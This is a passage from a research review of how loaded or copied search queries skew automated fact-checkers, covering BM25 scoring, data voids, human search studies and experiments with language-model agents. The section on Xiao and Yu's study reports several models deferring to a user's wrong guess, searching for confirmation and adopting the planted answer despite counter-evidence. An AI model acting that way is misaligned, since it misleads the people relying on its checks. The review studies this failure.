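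When evaluators make claims self-contained, they may also encourage copying by giving the model more words to copy. The extra context is often necessary. In 26.7% of the T5 failures that Prieto-Chavana and colleagues examined, the human query had used information from outside the claim. Added context also doesn't have to bias the query. In another of Zhuang's examples, the claim was that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors, and PASS-FC added the year 2023. One of the resulting queries, "United States nuclear reactors count 2023", included the year but not the disputed number, and the search returned the correct figure for 2023, which was 93.

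The greater danger is that the added context is wrong. PASS-FC takes its descriptions of people and things from the claim and the surrounding text, including the answer being checked. If a chatbot had written that the Harlow Bridge was "a steel bridge with a history of defects", the evaluator could attach that description to every claim about the bridge. A query for the closure date might then present the defects as fact, though nobody had checked them. Zhuang found that removing the time information lowered average accuracy from 76.0% to 74.1%, so context helps overall, but the study doesn't measure how often a false description gets into a query.

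The remaining explanation is that models tend to test a hypothesis by looking for cases that fit it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) addresses this tendency in rule discovery, not web search. In the best-known task of this kind, devised by the psychologist Peter Wason, participants learn that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a hidden rule and propose other sets of three to find out what it is. Someone who suspects "even numbers rising by two" and tries only sets like 8, 10, 12 will hear "yes" every time and never discover that any three rising numbers fit. Trying 1, 2, 3 would have exposed the mistake. Similarly, an evaluator that searches only for faulty steel at the Harlow Bridge may never find the corroded cables.

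The comparison is suggestive, but in rule discovery the experimenter answers every test truthfully, whereas a search engine may return pages that repeat a false claim. This could make a habit of looking for confirmation more harmful in fact-checking. Even so, a query worded to find support can still find a refutation. For example, a search for "Harlow Bridge faulty steel" may return an article explaining that the steel was sound. The neutral first queries from SAGE and PASS-FC suggest that a prompt can prevent the habit of looking for confirmation in at least some queries. The prompt and the usefulness of specific words are better-supported explanations, because the evidence for them comes from queries that real systems and people sent to search engines.

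## What a search engine returns for a loaded query

The harm from a loaded query depends on how the search engine ranks pages. A keyword search using the wording of a false claim favours pages that contain the same words. Many of those pages will repeat the claim, but fact-checks often quote the claim they refute, so the search can find them too.

### How BM25 scores a page

*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) gives the BM25 formula in the version used by the open-source search library Lucene:

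score(q, d) = Σᵢ IDF(qᵢ) × f(qᵢ, d) / [f(qᵢ, d) + k₁ × (1 − b + b × |d| / avgdl)]

IDF(qᵢ) = ln(1 + (N − n(qᵢ) + 0.5) / (n(qᵢ) + 0.5))

- q is the query, qᵢ is one of its words and d is the document.
- f(qᵢ, d) is the number of times the word occurs in the document.
- N is the number of documents in the collection, and n(qᵢ) is the number that contain the word.
- |d| is the document's length in words, and avgdl is the average length in the collection.
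- k₁ controls how much repetition adds to the score, and b controls how much length matters. Common values are 1.2 and 0.75.

The score is the sum of each query word's contribution, which is found by multiplying two factors. The first, inverse document frequency (IDF), is large for a word that few documents contain and close to zero for a word that nearly all of them contain. The second grows each time the document repeats the word, but by less each time, and it never reaches 1. A longer-than-average document needs more repetitions to get the same score. Word order and grammar do not affect the score. *BM25S* (2024) warns that many variants of the formula exist, so scores from two different programs may not be comparable.

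### Three pages about the Harlow Bridge

Suppose that a collection contains only these three pages:

- **Rumour:** "Harlow Bridge closed in 2024 because of faulty steel. Faulty steel, and the council knew it."
- **Inspection report:** "Harlow Bridge inspection, 2024. Cause of closure: corrosion in the main cables. All girders found sound."
- **Fact-check:** "Was Harlow Bridge closed in 2024 because of faulty steel? No. The cause was corroded cables."

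Each page has 16 words, so length makes no difference. The example counts only exact matches, which means that "closed" does not match "closure".

Take the word "faulty" in the rumour. Two of the three pages contain it, so its IDF is ln(1 + 1.5/2.5), or 0.47. The rumour uses it twice, so the second factor is 2/(2 + 1.2), or 0.625. Multiplying the two gives 0.29. "Harlow" occurs once in every page and adds only 0.06 to each score. Adding up the words gives these totals:

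| Page | Copied query: "Harlow Bridge closed 2024 faulty steel" | Neutral query: "Harlow Bridge closure 2024 cause" |
|---|---|---|
| Rumour | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| Inspection report | 0.18 | 0.84 |
| Fact-check | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The copied query returns the rumour first and the report last, and the neutral query reverses that order. An evaluator that reads only the top result would see the rumour with the copied query and the report with the neutral one. If it reads the top two results, it gets the fact-check with either query, so even the copied query gives it some counter-evidence.

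The fact-check scores well on the copied query because it quotes the claim. The rumour scores higher only because it repeats "faulty steel". If other words replaced the repetition, both pages would score 0.82, although one asserts the claim and the other denies it.

These scores depend on the pages chosen for the example, but the main result doesn't depend on exact matching. If the search engine also matched "closed" with "closure", the copied query would still rank the rumour first and the report last. With the neutral query, the report and the fact-check would both score 0.46, well above the rumour. In a larger collection, "Harlow" would be a rare word with a high weight. All three pages would then rank above pages about other bridges, but their order would still depend on the remaining words.

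The formula also can't detect a presupposition. "Why did faulty steel close the Harlow Bridge" gives the rumour 0.77, the fact-check 0.61 and the report 0.18, the same order as for the copied query. The formula doesn't interpret "not" either. The opposing query "Harlow Bridge closure steel not to blame" puts the report first with 0.57, but the rumour (0.42) ranks above the fact-check (0.34) because it contains "steel" twice. In keyword search, a query's assumptions and direction affect the ranking only through the words that express them.

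### Embedding search and re-rankers

Embedding search compares meanings, so it could in principle find the inspection report from the copied query, but embedding models also give higher scores to documents that share words with the query. In *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) compared how such models scored pairs of documents that differed in one respect. For the question "When was Seyhun born?", the models scored a page that spelled the name "Seyhun" higher than one that gave the same birth date but spelled the name "Seyhoun". Documents also scored higher if they were short, gave the relevant fact early or repeated the subject's name.

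These preferences can matter more than whether a page contains the answer. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the models scored a page that kept repeating the game's name above one that named the publisher. When Fayyaz and colleagues combined several biases in this way, even the best models chose the page with the answer less than 10% of the time. This is close to a worst case, because the researchers had placed the answer among sentences about an unrelated town in Nigeria. Still, a rumour about the bridge could easily be short, start with the bridge's name and repeat it, while an inspection report might not give the cause until page 30.

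Fayyaz and colleagues tested fairly small models, but *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shared wording can distort embedding similarity in large language models too, so size alone has not solved the problem. Both papers are about a preference for shared words, and neither shows that embedding search prefers pages that agree with the query.

Re-rankers are meant to correct the order of search results. Hagström, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Re-rankers are Steered by Lexical Similarities*, tested six of them on three datasets. One dataset contained 875 claims that fact-checkers had investigated, each with about four passages from the web. The researchers used each claim as the query, so this tests queries copied from the claim. They counted a passage as useful if it contained enough information to confirm or refute the claim.

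BM25 put a useful passage first for 66% of the claims. In the standard test, the best re-ranker did so for 73%, and one did so for only 65%. The re-rankers did especially badly on the fifth of claims where a useless passage matched the claim's words much better than any useful passage did. For these claims, the re-ranker BGE put a useful passage first only 24% of the time, compared with 85% for the rest. GPT-4o's figures were 32% and 83%. About half the passages in the whole dataset were useful, so picking one at random would probably have worked better for that fifth of claims.

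Re-rankers don't necessarily prefer pages that support a claim, because a useful passage could support or refute it. One example is the claim that WikiLeaks has published the first list of "black money" holders in Swiss banks. The refutation, that WikiLeaks never published such a list, uses many of the same words. Another passage mentions an attached "List of Black Money Holders from Wiki", which also resembles the claim but doesn't help settle it. Shared words can therefore lead to a fact-check, a useless page, or a page that repeats the claim.

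Hagström and colleagues raised GPT-4o's score from 73% to 83% by changing the re-ranker's prompt. They asked "Is the following claim accurate?" and named the person or source that had made the claim, instead of supplying the claim alone. Naming the source may account for some of the gain, but the result suggests that a designer who can't change the query may still be able to improve the ranking by telling the re-ranker what the search is for.

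Commercial search engines combine many signals and don't publish their full ranking methods, so an auditor can't calculate their scores as in the bridge example. Informal tests give mixed results. In *Confirmation bias in search*, Stafford describes asking Google whether Sheffield was an unsafe city. The answer called it the most dangerous major city in South Yorkshire, which has no other major city. When he asked whether it was a safe city, the answer called it one of the safest in the UK. After he posted this, people who had tried similar searches told him they saw no such difference. The effect of wording may therefore vary with the topic, the search engine and the user, and a few examples can't show how common it is.

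### Data voids

A *data void* is a subject on which few reliable pages use the words people search for. Better ranking can move the inspection report on the Harlow Bridge higher in the results because the report is in the collection and contains some of the query's words. In a data void, the matches may not include any reliable page to move up.

In *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) explain why data voids form around false news. Low-quality publishers use distinctive phrases and reuse one another's stories, so a search for one of those phrases can return several pages that seem to confirm each other. Reliable outlets often ignore the story or describe the subject in other words. Fact-checkers never examine most false stories and often take days or weeks to publish on the rest.

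One article in the study claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine" because of covid lockdowns and vaccine mandates. Of the searches that used "engineered famine", 63% returned at least one unreliable news site, while none of the searches that used "famine" without "engineered" did. Reliable pages about famine clearly existed, so the shortage of reliable results was specific to the phrase "engineered famine".

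This makes it risky to copy the most distinctive words in a claim. Specific words often help to find the right page, as the newspaper study by Prieto-Chavana and colleagues suggested, and BM25 gives them more weight because they are rare. But if only unreliable publishers use a phrase, that extra weight favors their pages. "Harlow Bridge" and "engineered famine" are both distinctive, but the first is safe to copy because anyone writing about the bridge will use its name, while the second is risky because it contains the disputed claim.

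### People who search to check false news

Aslett and colleagues ran five experiments to test whether searching online helps people judge news. They asked Americans to rate popular articles, encouraged or required some of them to search first, and compared the ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. In some experiments, the same people rated an article before and after searching. In all five, searching made people 5.7 to 10.7 percentage points more likely to rate a false or misleading article as true. In the second experiment, 17.6% of people who had correctly rated an article false or misleading changed their rating to true after searching, while 5.8% of those who had wrongly rated one true changed their rating to false or misleading.

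The fifth experiment recorded people's Google queries and the top ten results. The researchers counted a site as unreliable if it scored below 60 on NewsGuard, a service in which journalists rate the credibility of news sites. About 9% of queries consisted of the article's exact headline or web address. When people used the headline or address of a false article, 77% of the searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. Some of this difference came from searches returning the original article. Excluding that article, the figures were 57% and 18%.

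People whose results included at least 10% unreliable sites were more likely to believe false articles than people who had not searched, but those who saw only very reliable sites were not. The experiment randomly assigned whether people searched, but not their queries or results. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste in the headline, and they might have been easier to mislead whatever they typed. Aslett and colleagues say that this part of their analysis can't establish cause.

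Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles. In the fifth experiment, it raised correct ratings of true news by 15 percentage points, more than the 10.7-point rise in belief in false news. In that experiment at least, searching seems to have made people more accepting of news, true or false. The effect on true news was smaller or absent when the same people rated an article twice.

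Searching does not always increase belief in misinformation. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports that searching made misleading videos less credible to 104 participants, whose average rating of the content fell from 2.2 to 1.9. Aslett and colleagues' fourth experiment also covered covid news, in June 2020, but searching increased belief in false articles. The results therefore can't be explained solely by how easy it was to find reliable information about covid. The participants in the two studies also judged different material at different times.

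### What believers typed

Aslett and colleagues could say little about queries that borrowed only part of a headline, because they had coded only for exact headlines and addresses. In 2025, Elsweiler, Ateia and colleagues reanalysed the data from the fifth experiment to study partial copying in *Query Smarter, Trust Better?*. They analysed 765 queries about misleading articles from searches that ended in a clear judgement. The person searching correctly rejected the article for 411 of these queries and believed it for the other 354 (46.3%).

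Elsweiler and colleagues measured copying with the Jaccard coefficient, which is the number of distinct words two texts share divided by the number of distinct words in both texts combined. When people ended up believing the article, their queries overlapped heavily with its headline, and the overlap stayed high in later searches. When people rejected the article, the overlap started lower and fell with each query. Their queries also returned better sources, with an average NewsGuard score of 87.3, compared with 82.9 for believers.

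People who rejected the article tended to search more often, and later queries in a session usually returned slightly better sources. Searching again may have helped, but people who were already suspicious might have searched longer and chosen different words, so these patterns don't show that better queries changed anyone's mind.

The 4.4-point gap in source quality is only about a quarter of a standard deviation, and both averages are far above 60, the threshold for a reliable site. The averages leave out many pages, because only about 30% of those in the original data had a NewsGuard score. Elsweiler and colleagues assume that unrated sites are more likely to be poor. If so, the averages overstate the quality of both groups' results, and the true gap could be larger or smaller.

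NewsGuard rates the quality of whole sites, not whether a particular page supports a claim. A highly rated newspaper can repeat a false claim, while a little-known engineering blog correctly blames the cables. Elsweiler and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say they are developing measures of whether search results confirm or contradict a claim. Until researchers publish such measurements, the query logs can show only that copying went together with worse sources and more belief.

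### When a language model writes the queries

The second part of Elsweiler and colleagues' work is closer to automated fact-checking. They had Llama 3, an open language model with 8 billion parameters, write queries to check the 17 misleading articles from the fifth experiment. The model received either the headline, the headline and first paragraph, or the full article. It then wrote up to four more queries based on the titles and snippets of the top ten results, either alone or with the opening paragraphs of the top two pages. The researchers ran each of the six resulting strategies ten times using Bing.

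All the strategies returned highly rated sources. The first queries averaged 94.6 with the headline, 95.3 with the headline and first paragraph, and 94.1 with the full article. Only the difference between the last two was statistically significant, and barely so (p = 0.047). By the fifth query, all six strategies scored between 95.2 and 95.8.

Among the three starting points, the full-article strategies produced queries with the highest overlap with the headline, though overlap was low throughout, at 0.08 to 0.12. A designer therefore can't assume that a model will copy whatever short text it receives, or that more context will make it copy less. Evaluators that work from a single claim give the model less text than a headline and first paragraph, so a designer would have to count their copied queries directly.

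NewsGuard scores tended to rise from the first result to the tenth, so a system that keeps only the top three, as SAFE does by default, could miss better sources further down. For queries based on the full article, rewriting the query using only the titles and snippets worked slightly better than also using the opening paragraphs of the top two pages, with average scores of 94.9 and 94.2. Elsweiler and colleagues suggest that a weak first query brings up poor pages, which then lead to another poor query. Evaluators that search repeatedly face the same risk, as described earlier, though the measured difference here is less than one point.

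The simulation probably understates the risk of copying, because the articles were more than two years old when the researchers ran it. Nine of the 17 were no longer online, and many pages that had repeated them had probably disappeared or dropped in the rankings. The researchers removed results published after each article, including later fact-checks, so the results also differ from what an evaluator would find today. The high scores aren't evidence that Llama 3 writes better queries than people, since the people had searched Google while the false stories were new.

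### Search tips made little difference

Elsweiler and colleagues then tried to improve people's queries with a short tip next to the search results. The 200 participants each checked one of four recent misleading articles. They saw either one of four tips or none:

| Tip | Average source quality | Recognised the article as misleading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.4 | 60.0% |
| Read the first paragraph before searching | 90.3 | 57.1% |
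| Use your own words | 90.8 | 55.1% |
| Make several searches | 91.3 | 51.3% |
| Read all the results before writing a query | 91.9 | 77.8% |

The differences in source quality were not significant (p = 0.931). The group that read all the results had the highest percentage of correct judgements, but the researchers had not planned to compare these percentages and did not test them. With about 40 people in each group, this result could easily be due to chance.

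The tip most relevant to copying, "use your own words", had almost no effect on source quality. This doesn't show that wording is unimportant, because the tips may not have changed how people searched. Elsweiler and colleagues don't report whether people who saw this tip copied less. Across all the groups, queries that shared more words with the headline returned lower-rated sources, with a correlation of −0.26. A language model might follow the tip more reliably, but this study can't show whether that would improve its results.

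### When copying helps

Elsweiler and colleagues studied only misleading articles, and they point out that searching with a trustworthy article's words could have the opposite effect. If the Harlow Bridge's steel really had been faulty, the inspection report would probably have contained the words "faulty steel", and the copied query would have found it easily. Searches about true stories also seem less likely to return unreliable sites. In Aslett and colleagues' data, 15% of people who searched about a true article saw an unreliable site, compared with 38% for false or misleading articles.

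An evaluator doesn't know whether a claim is true before checking it, so it can't choose its query wording on that basis. If copying the claim's wording into the query generally brings up pages that agree with the claim, it will help confirm true claims and make false ones harder to catch. The effect on accuracy then depends on how many of the claims are false. A chatbot's answers may consist mostly of true claims, so an evaluator that copies their wording could score well on accuracy and still miss many of the chatbot's mistakes.

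## How far skewed evidence changes the verdict

A loaded query can fill the search results with pages that repeat a false claim, but the model won't necessarily accept the claim. It might give those pages less weight because the query was loaded, or rely on one good page among them. How much the pages should count is a question of probability.

### What three supporting pages are worth

Suppose each page returned by a neutral query supports the claim with probability 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. For a loaded query, the probabilities are 0.95 and 0.7. These numbers are illustrative, but the pattern is plausible. Most pages about a true claim agree with it however the query is worded, so loaded wording can raise the share of supporting pages more when the claim is false.

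A supporting page is evidence for the claim only to the extent that it would be less likely to turn up if the claim were false. For n independent pages that all support the claim, Bayes' rule gives:

odds after searching = odds before searching × [P(support if true) / P(support if false)]ⁿ

With the neutral query, each supporting page multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Three pages turn even odds into 27 to 1, a probability of 96%. With the loaded query, each supporting page multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.7, or about 1.36, so three pages give 2.5 to 1, or 71%. A verifier that ignores how it found the pages will report 96% in both cases. It would take 11 supporting pages from the loaded query to justify the same confidence as three from the neutral query.

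The same method covers less tidy results:

| What the search returns | Justified belief, neutral query | Justified belief, loaded query |
|---|---|---|
| Three independent supporting pages | 96% | 71% |
| Two supporting pages and one that doesn't support the claim | 56% | 23% |
| Three copies of one supporting page | 75% | 58% |

In the second row, a verifier that ignores the query would slightly favour a claim that it should probably reject. The third row resembles a search in a data void, which can return three pages that together provide no more evidence than one.

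A page that fails to support the claim is strong evidence against it, reducing the odds that the claim is true by a factor of 7 with the neutral query and 6 with the loaded one. But the loaded query returns such pages less often. If the claim is false, all three pages will support it 2.7% of the time with the neutral query and 34% of the time with the loaded one. An evaluator could correct for this only with a rough estimate of how far its query had skewed the results, and none of the evaluators described earlier makes one.

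### A slanted search with almost the same verdicts

*(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) measured the effect on real claims by slanting the search in HerO and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. HerO searches with an imagined fact-checking article about the claim. For 500 AVERITEC claims, the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 wrote these articles under four instructions. One asked for a passage supporting the claim, one for a passage refuting it, and one for a balanced passage. The fourth, the baseline, let the model support the claim, refute it, or call the evidence insufficient or conflicting.

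After that, all four versions worked the same way. Each retrieved texts with BM25, re-ranked them with embeddings, wrote questions that the retrieved sentences answered, and based its verdict on the question-answer pairs.

The slant did change the search results. Bakke and Heggelund used the Jaccard coefficient to measure how much the versions overlapped in the documents they retrieved, rather than in their words. The coefficient was 0.42 between the supporting and refuting versions and 0.56 between the refuting and balanced ones. When two versions retrieved the same documents, the order often differed.

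The verdicts moved much less. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of claims.

| Verdict | Baseline | Change with supporting articles | Change with refuting articles | Change with balanced articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 142 | +20 | 0 | −1 |
| Refuted | 334 | −20 | −4 | 0 |
| Not enough evidence | 12 | 0 | 0 | +4 |
| Conflicting evidence | 12 | 0 | +4 | −3 |

Supporting articles raised the share of *supported* verdicts by 4 percentage points. In the other two versions, the share of each label changed by less than one point. Bakke and Heggelund conclude that the verdict step is remarkably robust to differences in the evidence, but the experiment is weaker evidence for this than it appears from the table.

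The evidence differed by less than Bakke and Heggelund say. They describe about half of the retrieved documents as unique to each slant, but a Jaccard coefficient of 0.5 means that half of the *combined* documents are unshared. If two sets are the same size and their coefficient is J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its documents with the other, so the coefficients of 0.42 and 0.56 leave about 41% and 28% of each set unshared. Bakke and Heggelund don't say whether they measured this overlap among the thousands of texts that HerO first retrieves or among the few that reach the verdict step. They also didn't label the documents by stance, so the supporting articles may have retrieved different documents that leaned no further towards the claim.

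Llama 3.1 also refused to write at least one supporting article for 94 of the 500 claims, but at least one refuting article for only two. When asked to support the claim that 5G causes covid-19, for example, it replied that it couldn't help. These refusals weakened the slant towards support on the kind of claim where it would be most worrying. They can't account for all the stability, though, because the model refused only 214 articles in total, about 2 of the 8 for each affected claim.

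The table also shows only net changes. If 30 claims move from *refuted* to *supported* and 10 move the other way, the table shows a change of 20. The overall scores suggest that some changes did cancel out like this. The AVERITEC score, which counts a correct verdict only when the evidence is also good enough, fell from 0.518 to 0.49 with the refuting articles. That is a loss of about 14 claims, while the labels show a net change of only 4. The evidence may also have become too poor for some correct verdicts to count.

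Bakke and Heggelund trace one claim through all four versions: that a US congressman had been part of a company that paid $75 million for hospice fraud. The correct verdict was *refuted*. The refuting and balanced versions reached that verdict, while the supporting version's verdict was conflicting evidence and the baseline's was too little evidence. The balanced and baseline versions list the same four pieces of evidence with nearly identical questions, so the difference between their verdicts probably has little to do with the search. Without repeated runs of the same version, we can't tell how many of the 20 extra *supported* verdicts came from the slant and how many from ordinary variation between runs.

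Even at face value, the effect is not negligible for someone who relies on *supported* verdicts, because 20 more of them is a 14% increase over the baseline's 142. This version's score fell by about 19 claims, as one would expect if most of the new verdicts were wrong, though the published figures don't prove that they were.

### A wrong guess from the user

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, found much larger effects when models chose their own searches. A program generated small worlds of fictional people and events, so no model could know the answers beforehand. Each world had 19 to 29 documents, typically 17 or 18 words long. For this test, three documents supported the right answer, three supported a wrong one and the rest were irrelevant. The correct documents were first-hand records from the time and the misleading ones were later attributions,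 so a careful reader had a reason to prefer the correct ones.

One question was who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables. In the control condition, the model received only the question. In the other, the user also suggested the wrong candidate, adding, "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?" The model could search by keyword, which returned up to three documents with short snippets, or open a document in full. It could take up to eight of these actions before answering.

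A fact-checking evaluator that receives a whole claim is in much the same position as a model that receives a guess in the experiment, and the control condition is like SAGE's first query, which leaves the answer out. The main difference is that the user in the experiment says they believe the guess, while an evaluator usually receives its claim without an endorsement.

The table compares the two conditions for nine models, with 197 to 200 pairs of trials per model. The last column covers only trials with the wrong guess in which the model opened counter-evidence. It gives the percentage that still ended in an incorrect answer naming the planted candidate.

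| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Counter-evidence surfaced: no guess → wrong guess | Counter-evidence opened: no guess → wrong guess | Wrong after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 76% → 21% | 76% → 21% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 76% → 35% | 76% → 33% | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 76% → 66% | 58% → 26% | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 76% → 75% | 75% → 68% | 45% |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 76% → 75% | 76% → 74% | 25% |
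| Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 75% → 75% | 75% → 74% | 18% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 76% → 76% | 74% → 75% | 0% |
| Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | 80% → 81% | 77% → 78% | 1% |
| Opus 5 | −2.0 | 77% → 79% | 77% → 77% | 0% |

Xiao and Yu also ran Anthropic's Fable 5 but left it out of this comparison because it returned many empty answers, with more in one condition than in the other. For the six models that lost accuracy, most of the loss came from wrong answers rather than refusals to choose.

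Luna and Sol, both from OpenAI, are the clearest examples of models whose searches went wrong because of the query. With the wrong guess, they usually never saw the documents that contradicted it. When Sol did open one, it never gave the wrong candidate as its answer. Xiao and Yu also found that the wrong guess raised the share of queries containing the guessed name from 14% to 79% for Luna and from 15% to 68% for Sol. (Even without a guess, a query can contain the name because the model may have read it in earlier results.) For Luna, the share of searches that returned more documents for the wrong candidate than for the right one rose from 40% to 84%.

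This comes close to directly measuring the effect of a copied query, but it doesn't show why the models wrote such queries. A model biased toward confirming the guess will search for Maren Corvane, and so will a model that is checking it fairly. Because the search tool ranks documents by keywords, either query brings up the documents that name her. There are three such documents and the tool shows up to three results, so a single query containing her name could fill the whole page. Xiao and Yu say their design can't separate copied words from a preference for confirmation.

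Alibaba's Qwen3-Next went wrong after the search, when selecting which documents to open. Its searches returned counter-evidence in 66% of trials, but it opened that evidence in only 26%. The snippets often showed which side a document supported, so the model may have been skipping documents whose snippets showed that they disagreed with the user. A better query would have helped little unless it also changed which documents the model opened.

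Searches by Haiku 4.5, GLM-5 and MiniMax M2.5 turned up counter-evidence about as often as before, and Haiku and GLM-5 opened it about as often, but all three models' answers got worse. Among trials in which GLM-5 had opened counter-evidence, the share ending with the planted candidate rose from 1% to 25%. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) examines a similar failure by tracking how three open models rank a retrieved answer against a competing asserted one from layer to layer. The two answers separate only in the final third of the layers, and when the model fails to update, the asserted answer ends up ranked higher.

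Models can respond to counter-evidence when it is decisive and nothing opposes it. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) reports 33 cases in which a Qwen model had given an answer without enough support. The model withdrew all 33 answers when it received evidence that ruled them out, and changed none when it received a response with no information. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, by contrast, the model usually has to choose between documents that disagree, and a user's guess can influence that choice.

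The two Sonnet models and Opus 5, all from Anthropic, had no detectable loss. The results for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5 are precise enough to rule out an effect of more than five points in either direction. Opus 5 included the guessed name in 29% of its queries, up from 16%, but still found the counter-evidence. A loaded query therefore need not change the verdict if the model's other searches find the evidence it missed.

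### Deference and the order of results

The guess came from a user, so the models may have been deferring to a person rather than looking for confirmation. When Xiao and Yu asked models to state their own hypothesis before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent, and the only detectable one was a gain in accuracy for GLM-5. That fits deference but doesn't establish it, because the people in these worlds are fictional and a model that has not yet searched has little chance of naming the wrong candidate.

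Wording can also influence an answer without changing the search. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) varied how users phrased health questions. Models gave the correct answer most often when the phrasing agreed with it, less often when the phrasing was neutral, and least often when it went against the correct answer. The order was the same across several arrangements of evidence, including one that supplied a single document. So if rewording a claim changes the verdict, the search may not be the cause.

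A correct guess from the user raised accuracy by 2.0 to 30.5 points depending on the model, with the largest gain for Luna. Luna's average accuracy would rise if the user's guesses were right more than about 59% of the time, but it would become much worse at catching wrong guesses. An evaluator that checks mostly true claims could face the same trade-off.

Xiao and Yu also tested the effect of ranking. The first page of results always contained one document supporting the right answer, one supporting the wrong answer and one irrelevant document, and the researchers swapped the order of the right and wrong documents. Putting the wrong document first made models more likely to adopt the wrong answer, by 7.6 to 66 points for the nine models with a clear effect. The increase was 26 points for Opus 5, which the planted guess hadn't affected. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the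 right document in only 58 of 200 trials, but it never adopted the wrong answer after doing so.

In the Harlow Bridge example, the copied query returned both pages but ranked the rumour above the fact-check. A model limited to a few actions (three in this experiment) may read the rumour and stop without reading the fact-check.

### Why the two studies might disagree

Slanting HerO's search changed a few verdicts, while a single sentence from a user lowered Luna's and Sol's scores by more than 40 points. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in many ways. Neither study tests which differences matter, so what follows is untested.

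One possible explanation is the size of the document pool. Bakke and Heggelund retrieved 5,000 texts per claim before narrowing them down. In a pool that large, articles for and against a claim may lead to much the same coverage, because both name the same people and events. The supporting articles about the congressman each named a different invented company, which can't match a real document about the case. The search results would then depend mostly on "hospice", "fraud" and the congressman's name, whichever version was used. In Xiao and Yu's worlds, where six documents matter and a search returns three, one name can change all the evidence the model gets.

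*Same Agent, Different Answers* (2026) tests the same questions while enlarging the searchable web index from one part to three and then seven. Running neutral and loaded queries at each size could show whether a larger index makes the verdict less sensitive to loaded wording.

Prior knowledge could also have kept HerO's verdicts stable, since its claims were real and Xiao and Yu's were fictional. *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested the same size of Llama 3.1 without evidence. Choosing between two labels, it judged 55% to 72% of claims correctly across three datasets, which suggests some relevant knowledge, but not a great deal. Bakke and Heggelund ran a similar test on their 500 claims. Without evidence, Llama 3.1 answered *not enough evidence* for 235 of them, and its verdict matched the full system's for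 only 31% of all claims. When it refuted a claim from memory, the full system agreed 81% of the time. Prior knowledge may therefore have protected some of the *refuted* verdicts, but it can't easily explain stability on the many claims that the model labelled *not enough evidence*.

The imagined articles may also contain facts the model has already learned. *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?* (2025) examines whether such articles help retrieval because the model has already learned the evidence, and its reviewers checked the articles for the same 500 claims for such knowledge. If a model has learned how a story ended, some of that could appear in its article even when the article is written to support the other side.

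Bernardelle and colleagues' results also suggest that HerO's verdicts may be stable because it makes little use of the evidence, rather than because it assesses the evidence well. When they gave Llama 3.1 the correct evidence, its accuracy rose by only 6 to 14 points. The verdicts of a model that gains so little from correct evidence might not change much when the evidence is somewhat worse.

The bias also enters the two systems differently. In HerO, the slanted article guides retrieval, and the verdict step uses question-answer pairs based on the retrieved evidence. In Xiao and Yu's experiment, the user's guess stays in the conversation while the model searches, chooses what to open and writes its answer. The guess's presence throughout seems the best explanation for the loss in Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax, whose searches hardly changed. It also means that loaded queries account for most of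 the loss in only two of the six affected models.

Finally, HerO is a fixed pipeline that always passes its selected evidence to the verdict step, while a free agent can ignore a document or stop early. Xiao and Yu's experiment on order gives this explanation some support, because order had no detectable effect on nine of the ten models when all the evidence was in the prompt in full. But that version also removed the need to search and open documents, so the difference may not be due to the fixed evidence alone. Order can also matter in a fixed pipeline if there is enough text. Bernardelle and colleagues surrounded the evidence with up to about 16,000 tokens (word fragments) of irrelevant material, and accuracy was generally lower when the evidence was in the middle than when it was at either end.

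Some of the disagreement may come only from differences in measurement. Xiao and Yu compared each model's answers to the same question in both conditions and knew which documents counted against the guess. Bakke and Heggelund published totals for each label. If they had counted every changed verdict, HerO might have looked less stable.

### When verdicts become training rewards

A false *supported* verdict can do further harm when developers use it to train a model. FACTALIGN, the training method of Huang and Chen, favours sentences in which the evaluator marks every statement as supported, so one false *supported* verdict on the Harlow Bridge claim could train the model to imitate a sentence it should avoid.

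FACTALIGN also judges whole answers, and treats an answer as good if its F1 score is above 0.75. This score combines the share of supported statements with credit for giving up to 100 statements. An answer with 100 statements gets full credit for length, so it passes if more than 60 are supported. If only 55 are supported, the answer should score 0.71 and fail. But if the evaluator wrongly accepts 6 of the 45 unsupported statements, the answer scores 0.76 and passes, and the model learns to favour it.

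Other reward formulas can be just as sensitive. *Only Say What You Know* describes a reward, built on the evaluator VeriScore, that includes the share of claims judged supported and a credit for detail based on the number of such claims. One false *supported* verdict raises both the share and the credit.

How much damage such errors do depends on their pattern. In a standard model of training with an unreliable checker, which Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, set out in a survey of 58 studies, random errors multiply the useful signal by:

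J = 1 − (share of wrong answers accepted) − (share of right answers rejected)

A verifier could accept a claim only when all three pages support it. Given the probabilities from the start of this section, it would accept 2.7% of false claims and reject 27.1% of true ones with the neutral query, so J would be 0.70. With the loaded query, it would accept 34.3% of false claims and reject 14.3% of true ones, so J would be 0.51. Training would get about a quarter less signal from the loaded query, but training would still move in the right direction.

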